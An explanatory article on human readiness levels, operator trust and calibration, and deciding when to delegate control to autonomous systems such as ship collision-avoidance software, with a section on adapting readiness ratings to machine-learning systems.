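# Human readiness levels, operator trust and the decision to hand control to an autonomous system

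## What readiness, trust and delegation mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a planetary rover or a self-driving car, that makes some decisions itself within the authority people have given it. Before it takes control, someone has to judge whether the system and its users are ready for each other. Whoever then works with it has to judge how far to trust it. Engineers and psychologists have studied these judgements since the 1970s, mostly in aviation, spaceflight and industrial control, and they sometimes use the same word for two different things.

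A cargo ship might have a collision-avoidance system on its bridge that tracks other vessels, calculates which of them will pass too close, and proposes a change of course. If the officer of the watch allows it, the system also steers the ship through the manoeuvre.

### Releasing a system and using it

People decide twice whether to give this system control. First, the shipping company and the authority that certifies the ship decide ashore, from test results, whether to release the system for use at sea. Their decision holds for every voyage until someone revises it. Then, in each encounter with other ships, the officer on the bridge decides whether to hand control to the system or steer the ship herself, and she can change that decision minutes later. Releasing the system and handing it control are both acts of delegation, because in each case someone gives the system authority to carry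 out a task within stated limits.

The new international rules for autonomous ships cover both the decision to release a system and the later decisions to leave it in control. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for these ships. According to IMO (2026), the code should hold them to safety standards equivalent to those for conventional ships, which is a test for release. Crew who manage such a ship, on board or from shore, should also be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify the decisions it initiates and override it, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026). Those abilities matter only if someone keeps deciding, in each encounter, whether to leave the system in control. The master remains responsible for the ship even when not aboard, as SWZ Maritime's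 *IMO adopts first global code for autonomous ships* (2026) notes. The code has applied to large cargo ships on international routes since 1 July 2026, on a voluntary basis at first.

Spaceflight has the same division of labour. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), a proposal from a working group of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, describes NASA's certification as a one-time audit of a design, however many copies are built. The operators of each mission then decide when and how much to use the system. Psychologists call this an "automation usage decision", a term that *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) applies to any choice between relying on automation and using a manual or less advanced alternative.

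A decision to release a system, however careful, usually cannot replace the officer's decision to hand it control. Testers establish an operational envelope, the tasks and conditions within which people can operate the system safely. The envelope may include heavy rain and dense traffic, but nobody ashore has seen tonight's rain and traffic or knows what else the officer has to attend to. The exceptions are cases in which a person would have no time to choose. The US Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) describes a system on F-16 fighters that watches for an impending crash into the ground, takes control at the last possible instant, flies the recovery and hands the aircraft back. The Air Force decided to allow those handovers when it fielded the system, so the release decision could not rely on a pilot to judge each one as it happened.

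### Two meanings of human readiness

*Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), a standard from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, defines "human readiness" as the readiness of a technology for its intended users in the environment where they will work with it. The human readiness level (HRL) rates this from 1 to 9. The standard does not cover the "current physical or mental readiness" of the operators.

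"Human readiness" can therefore refer to the technology or to its operator, and an HRL measures only the technology's readiness. It covers whether the officer can read the collision display at night and whether the warnings leave her enough time to act. Somebody has to check separately whether she has slept, has trained on this version of the software and could take the helm within a minute.

Even a high HRL does not certify that particular operators are fit for duty, although specialists award the upper levels only after tests with users. The definitions call for "representative users", people with the relevant characteristics of the target population, who may or may not end up operating the system. As part of the design, specialists also work out what training the users will need, but this does not establish that a particular officer took the course, remembers it and is awake. At HRL 9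 the intended users are operating the system and specialists monitor how they fare. This may reveal after the fact that crews are tired or badly trained, but it does not establish beforehand that the crew on a given watch is fit.

A technology is not ready just because its operator is. A rested, experienced officer can still misread a display that shows two operating modes almost identically. The US Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist reports that even highly trained pilots did not fully understand all the modes of their automated flight systems. A system that works well can also make the person monitoring it less ready, because, as the same office notes, vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes of monitoring. An officer who was fit to take over at midnight may no longer be fit at one o'clock, after an hour of watching a system run without problems.

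The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society built the HRL scale to match the older technology readiness level (TRL) scale level for level, so that a programme manager could see when a system's two levels differed. NASA began to develop TRLs in the 1970s to judge how mature a technology was for use in space, and settled on nine levels in the 1990s. The US Air Force and the European Space Agency later adopted the scale. At TRL 1, researchers have observed and reported basic principles. At TRL 4, components work in a laboratory; at TRL 6, a prototype works in a relevant environment; and at TRL 7, it works in an operational one. At TRL 9, the actual system has been proven in successful missions. Because TRLs describe technical maturity, our collision-avoidance system could move up the scale by tracking vessels faultlessly in trial after trial, even if the officers on board struggled to understand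 its warnings.

### Maturity and autonomy

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish readiness levels, which describe how mature a system is, from levels of autonomy, which describe which roles fall to the human and which to the machine. The two are easy to confuse because both are numbered. The best-known autonomy scale is for cars and runs from 0 to 5. At level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions but may signal the human to take over. By level 4, it may have no steering wheel.

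The US Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist lists six common levels, which the ship can illustrate.

| Level of autonomy | What happens on the bridge |
|---|---|
| Fully manual | The officer watches the traffic, chooses the course and steers |
| Implementation aiding | The officer chooses the course and the system steers it |
| Situation awareness support | The system combines radar and other data into one picture; the officer decides |
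| Decision aiding | The system ranks possible manoeuvres; the officer decides |
| Supervisory control | The system detects, decides and steers; the officer sets goals and can intervene |
| Full autonomy | The system does everything, and the officer can neither guide it nor intervene |

A system further down this table is not necessarily better. A decision aid that a fleet has used for ten years is mature but does little by itself, while an untested prototype may steer a ship with nobody aboard. Levels also apply to individual functions, so a whole ship rarely has just one. For example, the officer may let the system keep the course while she handles the radio and the traffic. She can also change the level during a watch, which the Air Force office calls a dynamic decision.

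The two kinds of scale are connected in one respect, because a change in what the system decides also changes the human work that a readiness rating covers. If the officer moves from choosing among ranked manoeuvres to supervising a system that chooses them, her work changes from deciding to noticing when something has gone wrong. People find it harder to keep track of a situation when a machine generates and selects the options than when it gathers information or carries out actions. A readiness rating earned with the decision aid is therefore weak evidence that the same software is ready for use under her supervision, even if the code is unchanged.

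### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The officer cannot check every calculation before the ferries arrive, so she acts on an expectation of how the system will perform. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of trust research from psychology to organisation theory, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help her reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Here the agent is the collision-avoidance system and the goal is a safe passage. The outcome is uncertain because a ferry may turn, and the officer could lose the ship if a manoeuvre is wrong. She would not need to trust the system if she knew every vessel's future track.

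Some researchers define trust differently. The definition that Lee and See call the most widely used treats it as a *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party, and some researchers go further and identify trust with the act of depending on someone. Lee and See object that such definitions mix trust up with everything else that shapes behaviour. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. In this sequence, trust is an attitude, and reliance is the operator's behaviour of accepting the system's output or leaving the system in control.

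Trust and reliance do not always go together. An officer may trust the system and still steer by hand because she has no time to set it up. Hobbs and colleagues report that operators with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they do not trust it. Operators who are confident in their own skill and doubt the automation tend to prefer manual control. If a company's logs show the system engaged on every watch, the company knows that its officers rely on the system, but not whether they trust it or are merely overstretched.

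Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Lee and See equate it with the automation's capability. Hobbs and colleagues use a more demanding definition: the system's actual competence to do its job, given how much authority it has and what its actions could lead to. The same software can therefore be trustworthy in one role but not another. It may be good enough to recommend a turn that an experienced officer will check, but not to make that turn unsupervised in a narrow strait. The definition from Hobbs and colleagues suits decisions about delegation better, because whoever applies it has to specify how much authority the system will have.

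Lee and See wrote about automation, which they defined as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, a definition broad enough to include the ship's system. They also held that the automation of their day did not show truly autonomous behaviour, so their definitions apply to later systems more safely than their experimental findings do.

### Calibration, over-reliance and under-reliance

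Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when trust falls short of them. A mismatch can arise even if the person's trust stays the same, because the system can become less trustworthy. In one of their examples, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground.

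Trust that is well calibrated on average can still be wrong in particular situations. Suppose a ship's collision-avoidance system handles 98 of every 100 encounters correctly in open water and 82 of every 100 among fishing boats, and the ship meets both situations equally often. An officer who expects the overall rate of 90 in 100 everywhere trusts the system too little in open water and too much among fishing boats, where it fails nine times as often. Lee and See use the term resolution for how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. The officer needs both because she is deciding whether to rely on the system in a particular encounter.

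Operators can rely on automation too much or too little. In an influential 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". The officer over-relies if she leaves the system in control among the fishing boats, where it is unsuited to the task. She under-relies if she switches it off in open water, where it would have done the task well. "Over-reliance" and "under-reliance" are safer terms because the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society defines misuse differently, as improper interaction with a technology in ways its designers did not intend. An officer who operates the controls correctly and then stops watching commits misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense but hardly in the Society's.

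Parasuraman and Riley trace under-reliance mostly to false alarms and to designers who forget how rare the danger is. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, and the alarm sounds in every dangerous encounter and in 5% of the harmless ones. Over 1,000 encounters, the officer hears one genuine alarm and about 50 false ones. She will learn to ignore the alarm, even though it never misses a danger.

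They also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever the machine does not do. That is a fault in the release decision, and they warn that it can promote both misuse and disuse later. Officers who switch off a badly tuned alarm are making a poor choice, but someone else's earlier decision led them to it.

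Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust." If a company worried about under-reliance persuades the officer to trust the system more everywhere, she will use it more in open water, where that helps, but also among the fishing boats, where it is dangerous. The company cannot count on experience to correct trust that is too high or too low. People tend to monitor a highly trusted system less, so they may miss its occasional faults and go on trusting it. They leave a system they distrust switched off, so they see too little of it to learn that it has improved.

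Lee and See's conclusions leave room for operators to miss some errors. Watching a system takes time and attention, so it can be reasonable for an officer with other duties to rely on an imperfect system and accept some wrong outcomes. How many are acceptable depends on their consequences. Lee and See's advice also applies to choosing which system to release. A simpler, less capable system may sometimes serve better than a more capable one if its operators can tell when it is about to fail.

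## How to rate a system on the nine-level human readiness scale

The TRL scale leaves out human performance, ease of use and user satisfaction, according to Salazar and Russi-Vigoya's *Technology Readiness Level as the Foundation of Human Readiness Level* (2021). The human readiness level scale covers them in nine levels. A team moves up the scale by answering yes-or-no questions about the research, design and testing it has finished.

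### Where the scale came from

Hector Acosta proposed human readiness levels at an aerospace medicine meeting in 2010. That year Phillips, a US Air Force major whom Acosta co-advised, turned the idea into nine levels in a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *The Development and Initial Evaluation of the Human Readiness Level Framework* (2010). Moens's thesis *Ready for Takeoff?* (2021) noted that developers and project managers still had not adopted the scale.

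Judi See, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, contributed most to the present version of the scale. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards*, she heard someone mention the scale in a 2015 talk, looked it up, and later asked people on the weapons programmes about it, who thought such a tool would help them. In 2019 she and Holly Handley, a professor at Old Dominion University, formed a working group to finish developing it. There were 38 contributors, including ten from the Department of Energy, ten from industry, four from NASA and one from the Army (See, 2020). A committee of eleven, with members from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Navy, General Motors and Northrop Grumman, among others, then wrote the standard for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES). The American National Standards Institute approved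 the standard in September 2021, and HFES provides it free.

The drafters copied the structure of the TRL scale because the people they wanted to reach already knew it. Mica Endsley, a committee member and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Sandia that generals at the Pentagon understood TRLs, so "we tried to map to those levels." Researchers compared the scale with nine earlier tools for managing human factors work and found that its distinctive use was communicating with executives, according to Handley, See and Savage-Knepshield's *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design* (2024).

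### The nine levels

The levels fall into three phases: research (HRL 1 to 3), demonstrations (HRL 4 to 6), and full-scale testing, production and use (HRL 7 to 9). The committee reworded HRL 6 and HRL 8 after its January 2021 draft. The table uses the later wording, as Handley and colleagues give it, but most of its detail on users and settings comes from the draft.

| Level | Work that completes the level | Users in the tests | Setting |
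|---|---|---|---|
| HRL 1 | Research on the human abilities, limits and risks that bear on an idea | Anyone available | Paper and laboratory |
| HRL 2 | Human-centred concepts and design guidelines; first task descriptions | Anyone available | Paper and laboratory |
| HRL 3 | Requirements that support human performance | Anyone available | Rough proof of concept |
| HRL 4 | Modelling, tests of parts of the task, comparison of design options | Anyone available | Mock-ups in a laboratory or controlled field setting |
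| HRL 5 | Evaluation of prototypes to inform the design | Representative users, independent of the design team | Simulation of parts of the mission, or the actual environment |
| HRL 6 | Mature design, demonstrated with objective measures | Representative users | Functional prototype in a high-fidelity simulation or the actual environment |
| HRL 7 | Design tested and verified, with recommended changes built in | Representative users | Final development system in an operational environment |
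| HRL 8 | Design tested, verified and approved; remaining problems resolved | Representative users | Production system in a representative environment |
| HRL 9 | Successful use across the operational envelope, with systematic monitoring | The intended users | System in service |

Handley and colleagues give an example of work at the lower levels, describing how a human factors team took a new version of US Army artillery software from HRL 1 to HRL 5. Forward observers, the soldiers who locate targets for the guns, use the existing version, Precision Fires-Dismounted, on a handheld device to send messages over military radios. The Army is developing the new version for observers who work inside vehicles.

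At HRL 1 the team studied which entrance tests observers pass and what they learn in 10 weeks of basic training and 11 weeks of specialist training. Observers operate laser range finders and targeting devices, so the designers looked for ways to connect these to the software automatically. Handley and colleagues claim that without the scale nobody would have considered an automatic connection so early, or perhaps at all. They offer no comparison to support the claim, and a team that had already built a version for soldiers on foot might well have thought of it anyway.

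At HRL 2, the team went back to the step-by-step scenarios it had written for the older version and marked what would change. For instance, an observer on foot may hold the range finder, whereas some vehicles have the laser built in. At this level, teams also start choosing measures of human performance, such as error rates, response times and workload, to find out early which are practical.

HRL 3 has the longest list of questions of the first four levels. Specialists have to analyse the tasks of every user role, the safety risks, and the staff and training the system will need. They then have to get the resulting requirements into the specification for the whole system, so that engineers have to meet them. For an autonomous system, the most important question at this level is probably how to divide the work between people and machine. The team developing our collision-avoidance system would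 have to examine, while the design could still change, whether the officer or the software should choose a manoeuvre, and what she would need to see to follow the software's choice.

Tests of parts of the task begin at HRL 4, and even crude tests can expose gaps in the analysis. In an exercise with the older artillery software, soldiers could not set up the routing lists the scenario required. Nobody had trained them to do it or written the step into the scenario, so the team had overlooked both the task and the training.

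Before HRL 5, a team may test with samples of convenience, such as college students, retired operators or its own designers. In wording released for public comment, HFES (2023) called such samples "no longer acceptable" by HRL 5 and required representative users from that level up. An engineer who helped design the warnings on a ship's bridge already knows what they mean, so his success in a test is weak evidence that an officer who has never seen them would understand them. Teams may bring in representative users earlier, as the artillery team did by using soldiers throughout.

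The draft describes HRL 6 as "a major step up in demonstrated human readiness." Specialists must now measure performance objectively, using a working prototype in a realistic simulation or the real environment. Before HRL 6, a team can rely on what users say. In its HRL 5 test, for example, the artillery team counted a task as a problem if fewer than 85% of soldiers rated it 3 or 4 out of 4 for ease of use. But people may find a task easy and still get it wrong, especially if they never learn of their mistake.

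Handley and colleagues also describe HRL 6 as covering the full range of usage scenarios and tasks, which the draft expected only at HRL 7. The draft's definition of the demands on users includes "non-normal conditions", so a full range has to include things going wrong. For the collision-avoidance system, this would include, for example, a radar failure halfway through a turn or a ferry that ignores the rules. The supervising officer has real work to do in these situations, and a test made up of smooth passages would miss them.

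At HRL 7, the team tests the final development system where people will use it, and the system must incorporate the earlier recommendations. At HRL 8, the team does the same with the production version, which is the last chance to find a problem before mass production.

At HRL 9, unlike the levels below it, the evidence comes from the system's use in service. Specialists keep monitoring the system after release, analyse errors and accidents, and look for improvements. This work is ongoing, whereas the TRL scale is complete once a system has been proven in successful missions. When Handley and colleagues wrote, the Army was still fielding the older artillery software, and the human factors team had begun to survey units that had used it for more than six months. Those surveys measured satisfaction, but the standard's description of HRL 9 also calls for analysis of errors.

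A rating applies only to one version of a system in one use. The vehicle version of the artillery software kept the same graphical interface, but the team started again at HRL 1 because the hardware, the user roles and some of the tasks had changed. The team could reuse much of its earlier evidence, so it moved through the levels faster the second time. Following that precedent, a shipping company should start again at HRL 1 before it lets a decision aid steer a ship.

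### How a team arrives at the number

The standard reserves the rating for "human systems experts", people with training or experience in human factors or a related field. They typically hold an advanced degree or certificate, and some have professional certification. Handley and colleagues say that at least one should sit on the design and development team. This gives the rater access to the evidence, but it also means the programme is in effect rating itself. Test participants must be independent of the designers from HRL 5 onwards, but the descriptions of the rater include no similar requirement.

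The rater answers a list of questions for each level. The lists that Handley and colleagues reproduce have 4 questions at HRL 1, 6 at HRL 2, 15 at HRL 3 and 14 at HRL 4. The rating is the last level at which the answer to every question is yes. The rater then writes down the reasons for the rating and passes both to the programme's managers.

See's *Human Readiness Levels Explained* (2021) illustrates the scale with a helmet-mounted display, a device that projects information into the wearer's view. In a made-up version of this example, a team has answered yes to all 25 questions at the first three levels and to 13 of the 14 at HRL 4. The exception is the question on environmental constraints, because nobody has proposed a way to keep the display readable in bright sunlight. Soldiers have tried a prototype in a simulator, and the team can answer yes to every question at HRL 5. The display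 still rates HRL 3 because of the one unmet question at HRL 4. Once the team recommends a remedy for the glare, such as a tinted visor, the rating rises to HRL 5.

At HRL 4, raters ask whether the team has identified and recommended strategies, and whether it has collected data on whether users meet the performance targets. The team can truthfully answer yes to both even if the strategies do not work yet and users miss the targets. The vehicle version of the artillery software rated HRL 5 although 13 issues in its latest test fell short of the 85% target. Some soldiers, for example, could not find out how to save a frequently used message as a favourite. The rating was still appropriate because HRL 5 is meant to inform a design that the team can still change, and is not a pass mark. Good results are required only at higher levels, where the team must have incorporated its recommendations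 (HRL 7) and resolved the remaining problems (HRL 8).

Teams also set their own pass marks. The Army's 85% is based on the expectation that a trained soldier should complete a mission-critical task at the first attempt 85% of the time. If a fire mission takes five such tasks in a row, and success on one does not affect the next, a soldier will complete all five without a slip only about 44% of the time (0.85 to the fifth power). Whether this is good enough depends on how quickly soldiers notice and correct a slip, which the percentage does not measure.

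The standard deliberately leaves the choice of tests and tools to the specialists, so that one scale can serve every industry. It refers them to existing handbooks and standards for human systems integration (fitting a system's design to the people who will run, maintain and support it). Specialists may also skip questions that do not apply. The artillery team skipped those on maintenance because the host platform handles the software updates.

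An organisation with no established methods therefore gets a scale but no procedure for producing the evidence. *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* (Handley, 2025) identifies this gap and proposes activities to fill it. An older aid covers the early levels. Since 2007, systems engineers have been able to add eight "Human Views" to their models of a design's parts and connections, to record information such as users' roles, tasks, training and limitations. Handley and colleagues matched 35 of the 39 questions at HRL 1 to 4 to one or more of these views. A team can use the matches to see where to file and find its evidence, but not to judge how good the evidence has to be.

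### Comparing the human rating with the technical one

Programme managers receive the HRL and the TRL together at major decision points, and much of the value of the HRL lies in the comparison. If the two match, human factors work has kept pace with engineering. If the HRL is lower, the engineers are making decisions that nobody has tested on users. The Society's January 2021 draft turns the gap into a level of risk. This is the part of its matrix that matters once prototypes exist:

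| | TRL 4 | TRL 5 | TRL 6 | TRL 7 | TRL 8 | TRL 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRL 4 | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| HRL 5 | Low | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| HRL 6 | Medium | Low | Low | High | Very high | Very high |
| HRL 7 | n/a | n/a | n/a | Low | High | Very high |
| HRL 8 | n/a | n/a | n/a | Medium | Low | High |
| HRL 9 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | Medium | Low |

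The risk is to the development programme and, through it, to the eventual users. "Low" means that the human-readiness work and the technical work are at similar stages. A system at HRL 5 and TRL 5 is low-risk in this sense but still far from ready for use on a ship's bridge.

The same lag carries more risk as the technology matures. A one-level lag is a medium risk at HRL 4 and TRL 5 but a high risk at HRL 6 and TRL 7. A three-level lag, at HRL 5 and TRL 8, is a very high risk. One answer can also change the risk rating. If the helmet display's electronics were at TRL 5, its HRL of 3 would put it at high risk, but a recommendation about glare would take it to HRL 5 and low risk.

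The draft's text and matrix are inconsistent in three places. From TRL 6 onwards, the text rates a lag of one level as high risk and a lag of two or more as very high. The matrix, however, rates HRL 5 at TRL 6 as only medium, and both HRL 4 at TRL 6 and HRL 5 at TRL 7 as only high. The reason given for the text's stricter rule is that teams need to prepare at level 6 for the change that comes at level 7. A programme near those levels should take its risk rating from the published standard and, if in doubt, assume the higher risk.

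At TRL 7, engineers freeze the design and move on to full-scale testing and production. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society cites estimates that about 70% of a system's lifetime costs are already committed by the detailed design phase, and that a change can cost up to 60 to 100 times as much once the design is final. At those rates, moving a warning light could cost $5,000 on a prototype and as much as $300,000 to $500,000 afterwards. The estimates date from the 1990s, and the multiple is presumably smaller for software that a company can update remotely, but it is unlikely to be smaller for physical features such as the layout of a bridge or the weight of a helmet.

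Besides the expense, a flawed part is hard to fix by TRL 7 because other parts of the system depend on it and the schedule may have no room for rework. Once the design is "set in stone," as See told Sandia, the only remedy left is to train people to cope with it. Every new crew then needs the extra training, and some people will forget it under pressure.

A TRL that lags behind the HRL is often harmless. Designers can test screens on paper or with mock-ups before any software exists, so a system may be at HRL 5 while its technology is at TRL 3. But HRL 7 requires real hardware and software. From that level on, an HRL above the TRL suggests that users tested something unfinished, which is why the draft rates HRL 8 at TRL 7 as a medium risk.

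The scale's developers have in mind failures like that of an Army system described by Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022). Its key functions were hard to use, and nobody had set a requirement that soldiers be able to carry it. The Army also found incomplete task analyses and little consideration of what users could manage physically or mentally. "Engineers had not considered the impact of human performance," said Heather James, an engineer at the laboratory who helped write the standard.

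An honest rater would have caught most of this at HRL 3. The questions at that level include whether the team has completed a task analysis for each user role, matched human limits to the demands of the system, and put the resulting requirements into the specification. If the answer to any of them had been no, the system would have stayed at HRL 2. If its technology had reached TRL 5 or beyond by then, the matrix would have shown a very high risk. But a programme that skips its task analyses may well skip its readiness rating too, and the scale would have helped only if somebody had applied it in time and a manager had been willing to act on the result.

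### Who uses it

The scale gained official standing only recently, and mostly in the United States. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 required the Department of Defense to review it, and the department adopted the standard in August 2025. In the department's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), Chris DeLuca, its director of specialty engineering, said the department had until then been unable to "quantify and communicate" how mature its human systems work was. See has suggested that the requirement could extend to contractors.

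The Army is the most visible user of the scale. Pamela Savage-Knepshield, an engineer at the defence contractor CACI and a co-author of the artillery paper, has applied it to four of the Army's command and control programmes for field artillery, all of them software. Handley and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet specifically demonstrated the scale on hardware, alone or combined with software, although they expected it to work there. This is a significant limitation for autonomous ships and vehicles.

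Congress also required the FAA to review the scale. The agency has finished its reviews and is working out how to use the standard, according to Sandia National Laboratories. NASA helped develop the scale through its four contributors to the working group. The standard is due for review every five years, starting in 2026, and See has been collecting suggestions from users.

Wider use has already brought some variation in how the levels are grouped. In slides on defence acquisition, O'Hara (2025) groups them by the decision that test reports should guide: acquisition strategy at HRL 1 and 2, design at HRL 3 to 5, and fielding at HRL 6 to 9. The standard divides them into phases at HRL 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. O'Hara therefore places HRL 6 with systems going into service, while in the standard it is still a demonstration with a prototype. Two officials could agree that a system is at HRL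 6 but disagree about whether they may field it.

### How far to trust the rating

Two systems with the same rating can have very different evidence behind them. A helmet display that fails one question at HRL 4 is rated HRL 3, and so is a display for which nobody has started the HRL 4 work. Raters may also have skipped different questions. The standard counts operators, maintainers and trainers as users, so a low rating may reflect a problem for any of these groups.

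Defenders of the scale can reply that the rater has to give reasons along with the number, and that the standard calls for documented evidence before a system moves up a level. The all-yes rule also has an advantage over an average, because a team cannot make up for a missing safety analysis with excellent screen layouts. This is a good reply as long as somebody reads the reasons, but it is weaker when the scale's main attraction is that a busy executive can take in the number at a glance.

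The rule also means that small disagreements between raters can produce large differences in ratings. Suppose one rater answers yes to all 39 questions at HRL 1 to 4, and a second, working independently, has a 98% chance of agreeing with her on each question. The chance that the second rater also gets the system to HRL 4 is only about 45% (0.98 to the 39th power). If he says no to a question at HRL 2, he will put the system at HRL 1. Real disagreements would probably cluster around a few vague questions, which would raise the chance of agreement, but raters who agree on nearly every question can still assign different levels.

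*A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)* says that the 2019 working group planned to evaluate the scale's reliability, validity and usability. When See summarised the group's progress a year later, she reported instead that the scale had proved useful for detecting problems in historical cases. That is encouraging, but participants may know the outcomes of such cases, and it is much easier to answer no to a question about task analysis if you know that the system failed. The Army's ratings cannot establish the scale's reliability either, because a single team produced them. A direct and inexpensive test would be to give several qualified raters the same evidence on a system still in development and compare their answers question by question.

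It is harder to find out whether a higher rating means fewer errors in service. See describes the scale as a shift from lagging indicators, which are human errors in systems already in use, to leading indicators, which are evidence of usability gathered beforehand. This is the strongest argument for having a scale, because waiting for lagging indicators means waiting for accidents. But a leading indicator is useful only if it predicts later errors, and Handley and colleagues argue only indirectly that the rating does. They cite research in which mature technology helped programmes to control costs and delays, and other research in which attention to users reduced errors, and conclude that attending to both should produce better systems. That is plausible, but it supports doing the human factors work, not specifically the claim that the rating measures how well a team has done it.

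Handley and colleagues' own case offers little evidence that the scale is useful, because the artillery software's HRL matched its TRL each time the TRL rose and the team calculated the HRL. They take this as a sign that human factors work can keep pace with engineering, and it may be. But a manager who already knows the TRL learns nothing from an HRL that always equals it. The scale is useful when the two differ, somebody acts on the difference, and the system improves as a result. An outside evaluation would also carry more weight, since two of the three authors sat on the committee that wrote the standard and the third applies it for a living.

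The Pentagon's adoption should make such an evaluation possible, because HRL 9 requires programmes to record errors in service. Researchers could compare those records with the ratings that systems held when they were fielded, allowing for differences in TRL and in how dangerous the work is. They would need some systems that entered service with a low HRL, most likely urgent wartime purchases. They would also have to separate errors that the design makes more likely from those of tired or untrained crews, which the rating was not meant to predict.

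## How readiness ratings are adapted to systems that learn or act on their own

A human readiness level (HRL) applies to one version of a system in one use, which suits software that rarely changes. It is less suited to a model that engineers retrain every month on new data, or to a spacecraft that chooses its own manoeuvres. Researchers have adapted readiness ratings to such systems in two main ways. One adds tests of the learned model to each HRL, and the other rates people's trust in the system on a separate scale.

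### What strains an ordinary rating

Retraining can change what a model does and how it reaches its results in unpredicted ways. Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, warn that this can disrupt the habits people have formed around a system and erode their trust in it. An update can do harm even when it improves the software. Suppose the first version of our collision-avoidance system mishandles 10 of every 100 encounters, all of them among fishing boats. The officer knows this, watches closely there and catches nine of the ten. After retraining, the system mishandles only 5 in 100, but they are scattered across all kinds of traffic. She no longer knows when to watch closely and catches two of the five, so she misses three errors instead of one, even though the software makes half as many.

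A rating can also go out of date even if the software stays the same, because teams, procedures and regulations change. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which sets technical standards for ships and checks that they meet them, gives an example in *Beyond Technology Readiness*. In 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost propulsion and steering in a storm with 1,374 people on board and nearly ran aground. The generators, which had too little oil, shut down as the ship pitched and rolled, and the crew faced more alarms than they could handle. According to ABS, small changes had accumulated over the years while training declined, until the crew had to make up for the system's shortcomings. No learning software was involved, and no single change would have prompted anyone to rate the system again.

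The operational envelope is harder to define for an autonomous system than for an ordinary machine. Engineers can track the size, weight and power consumption of a new satellite part as it matures. Hobbs and colleagues point out that autonomy consists of decisions, which depend on the quality and timing of incoming data and must be right in a wide and often poorly defined range of circumstances. HRL 9 requires successful use "across the operational envelope", but a team cannot show that it has covered circumstances it cannot list. Testing in space is also expensive and dangerous. Engineers cannot fully reproduce orbital conditions on the ground, and a collision during a trial could create debris that causes more collisions.

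Hobbs and colleagues argue that technology readiness levels were written for systems with human controllers, who bring values and an understanding of context that engineers did not have to build in. Programme managers could take much of the operator's competence for granted. When software makes the decision, someone has to establish that competence by testing, and the people who hand over authority have to judge whether the tests are good enough.

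### Two exit criteria at every level

Yalim and Handley keep the nine human readiness levels but give each one two exit criteria, a technical one concerning the data and the model and a social one concerning the people who will use them. A system must meet both before it leaves a level.

Their example is software that decides which repairs an organisation should do first. Engineers, technicians and managers have many failure records, which they interpret differently depending on their experience. A machine-learning model would rank the work orders to save effort and make the rankings more consistent, while people keep oversight.

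| Level | Technical criterion | Social criterion |
|---|---|---|
| HRL 1 | Identify the maintenance records the model will need | Study the staff's roles and how they interpret records |
| HRL 2 | Collect, label and clean the records | Choose design guidelines, perhaps with a concept for the screens |
| HRL 3 | Choose candidate models and plan experiments to compare them | Specify how staff will learn which jobs are urgent |
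| HRL 4 | Train and tune the model to meet set targets | Have staff rank jobs with an early prototype |
| HRL 5 | Compare the model's output with experts' judgements in simulation | Have staff rank jobs with a realistic prototype |
| HRL 6 | Build the model into the work-order system and verify it | Test staff on the combined system, from routine jobs to emergencies |
| HRL 7 | Measure errors on live work orders | Test the final system with staff in live operation |
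| HRL 8 | Monitor the model, with alerts and a way to retrain it | Test the full range of scenarios in real operations |
| HRL 9 | Keep monitoring and audit the rankings for bias | Review privacy, fairness and transparency |

The reason for having both criteria is clearest at HRL 7. The technical measures include accuracy, precision (the share of flagged jobs that really are urgent) and recall (the share of urgent jobs that the model flags). Suppose 20 of 1,000 work orders are urgent, and the model flags 60, including 18 of the urgent ones. Its recall is 90%, its precision 30% and its accuracy 95.6%. A useless model that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 98%. Even with the right technical measures, only a test with staff can show whether they will find the two urgent jobs that the model missed, and whether they will still read the flags carefully after 42 false ones.

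At HRL 5, the team has to check that the model's rankings agree with those of experts, but the organisation wanted a model because its experts disagree. If two engineers rank the same 50 jobs differently, the model cannot match both. The team would have to decide beforehand whose judgement counts or, better, compare the rankings with what later broke down.

Combining the two criteria also hides the gap that a manager can see when the HRL and the TRL are separate. If a level requires both criteria, a model that has passed live tests but has had only early trials with staff would be at HRL 4, and so would a model with excellent screens but poor data. A team that adopts the method should report its progress on each criterion as well as the combined level.

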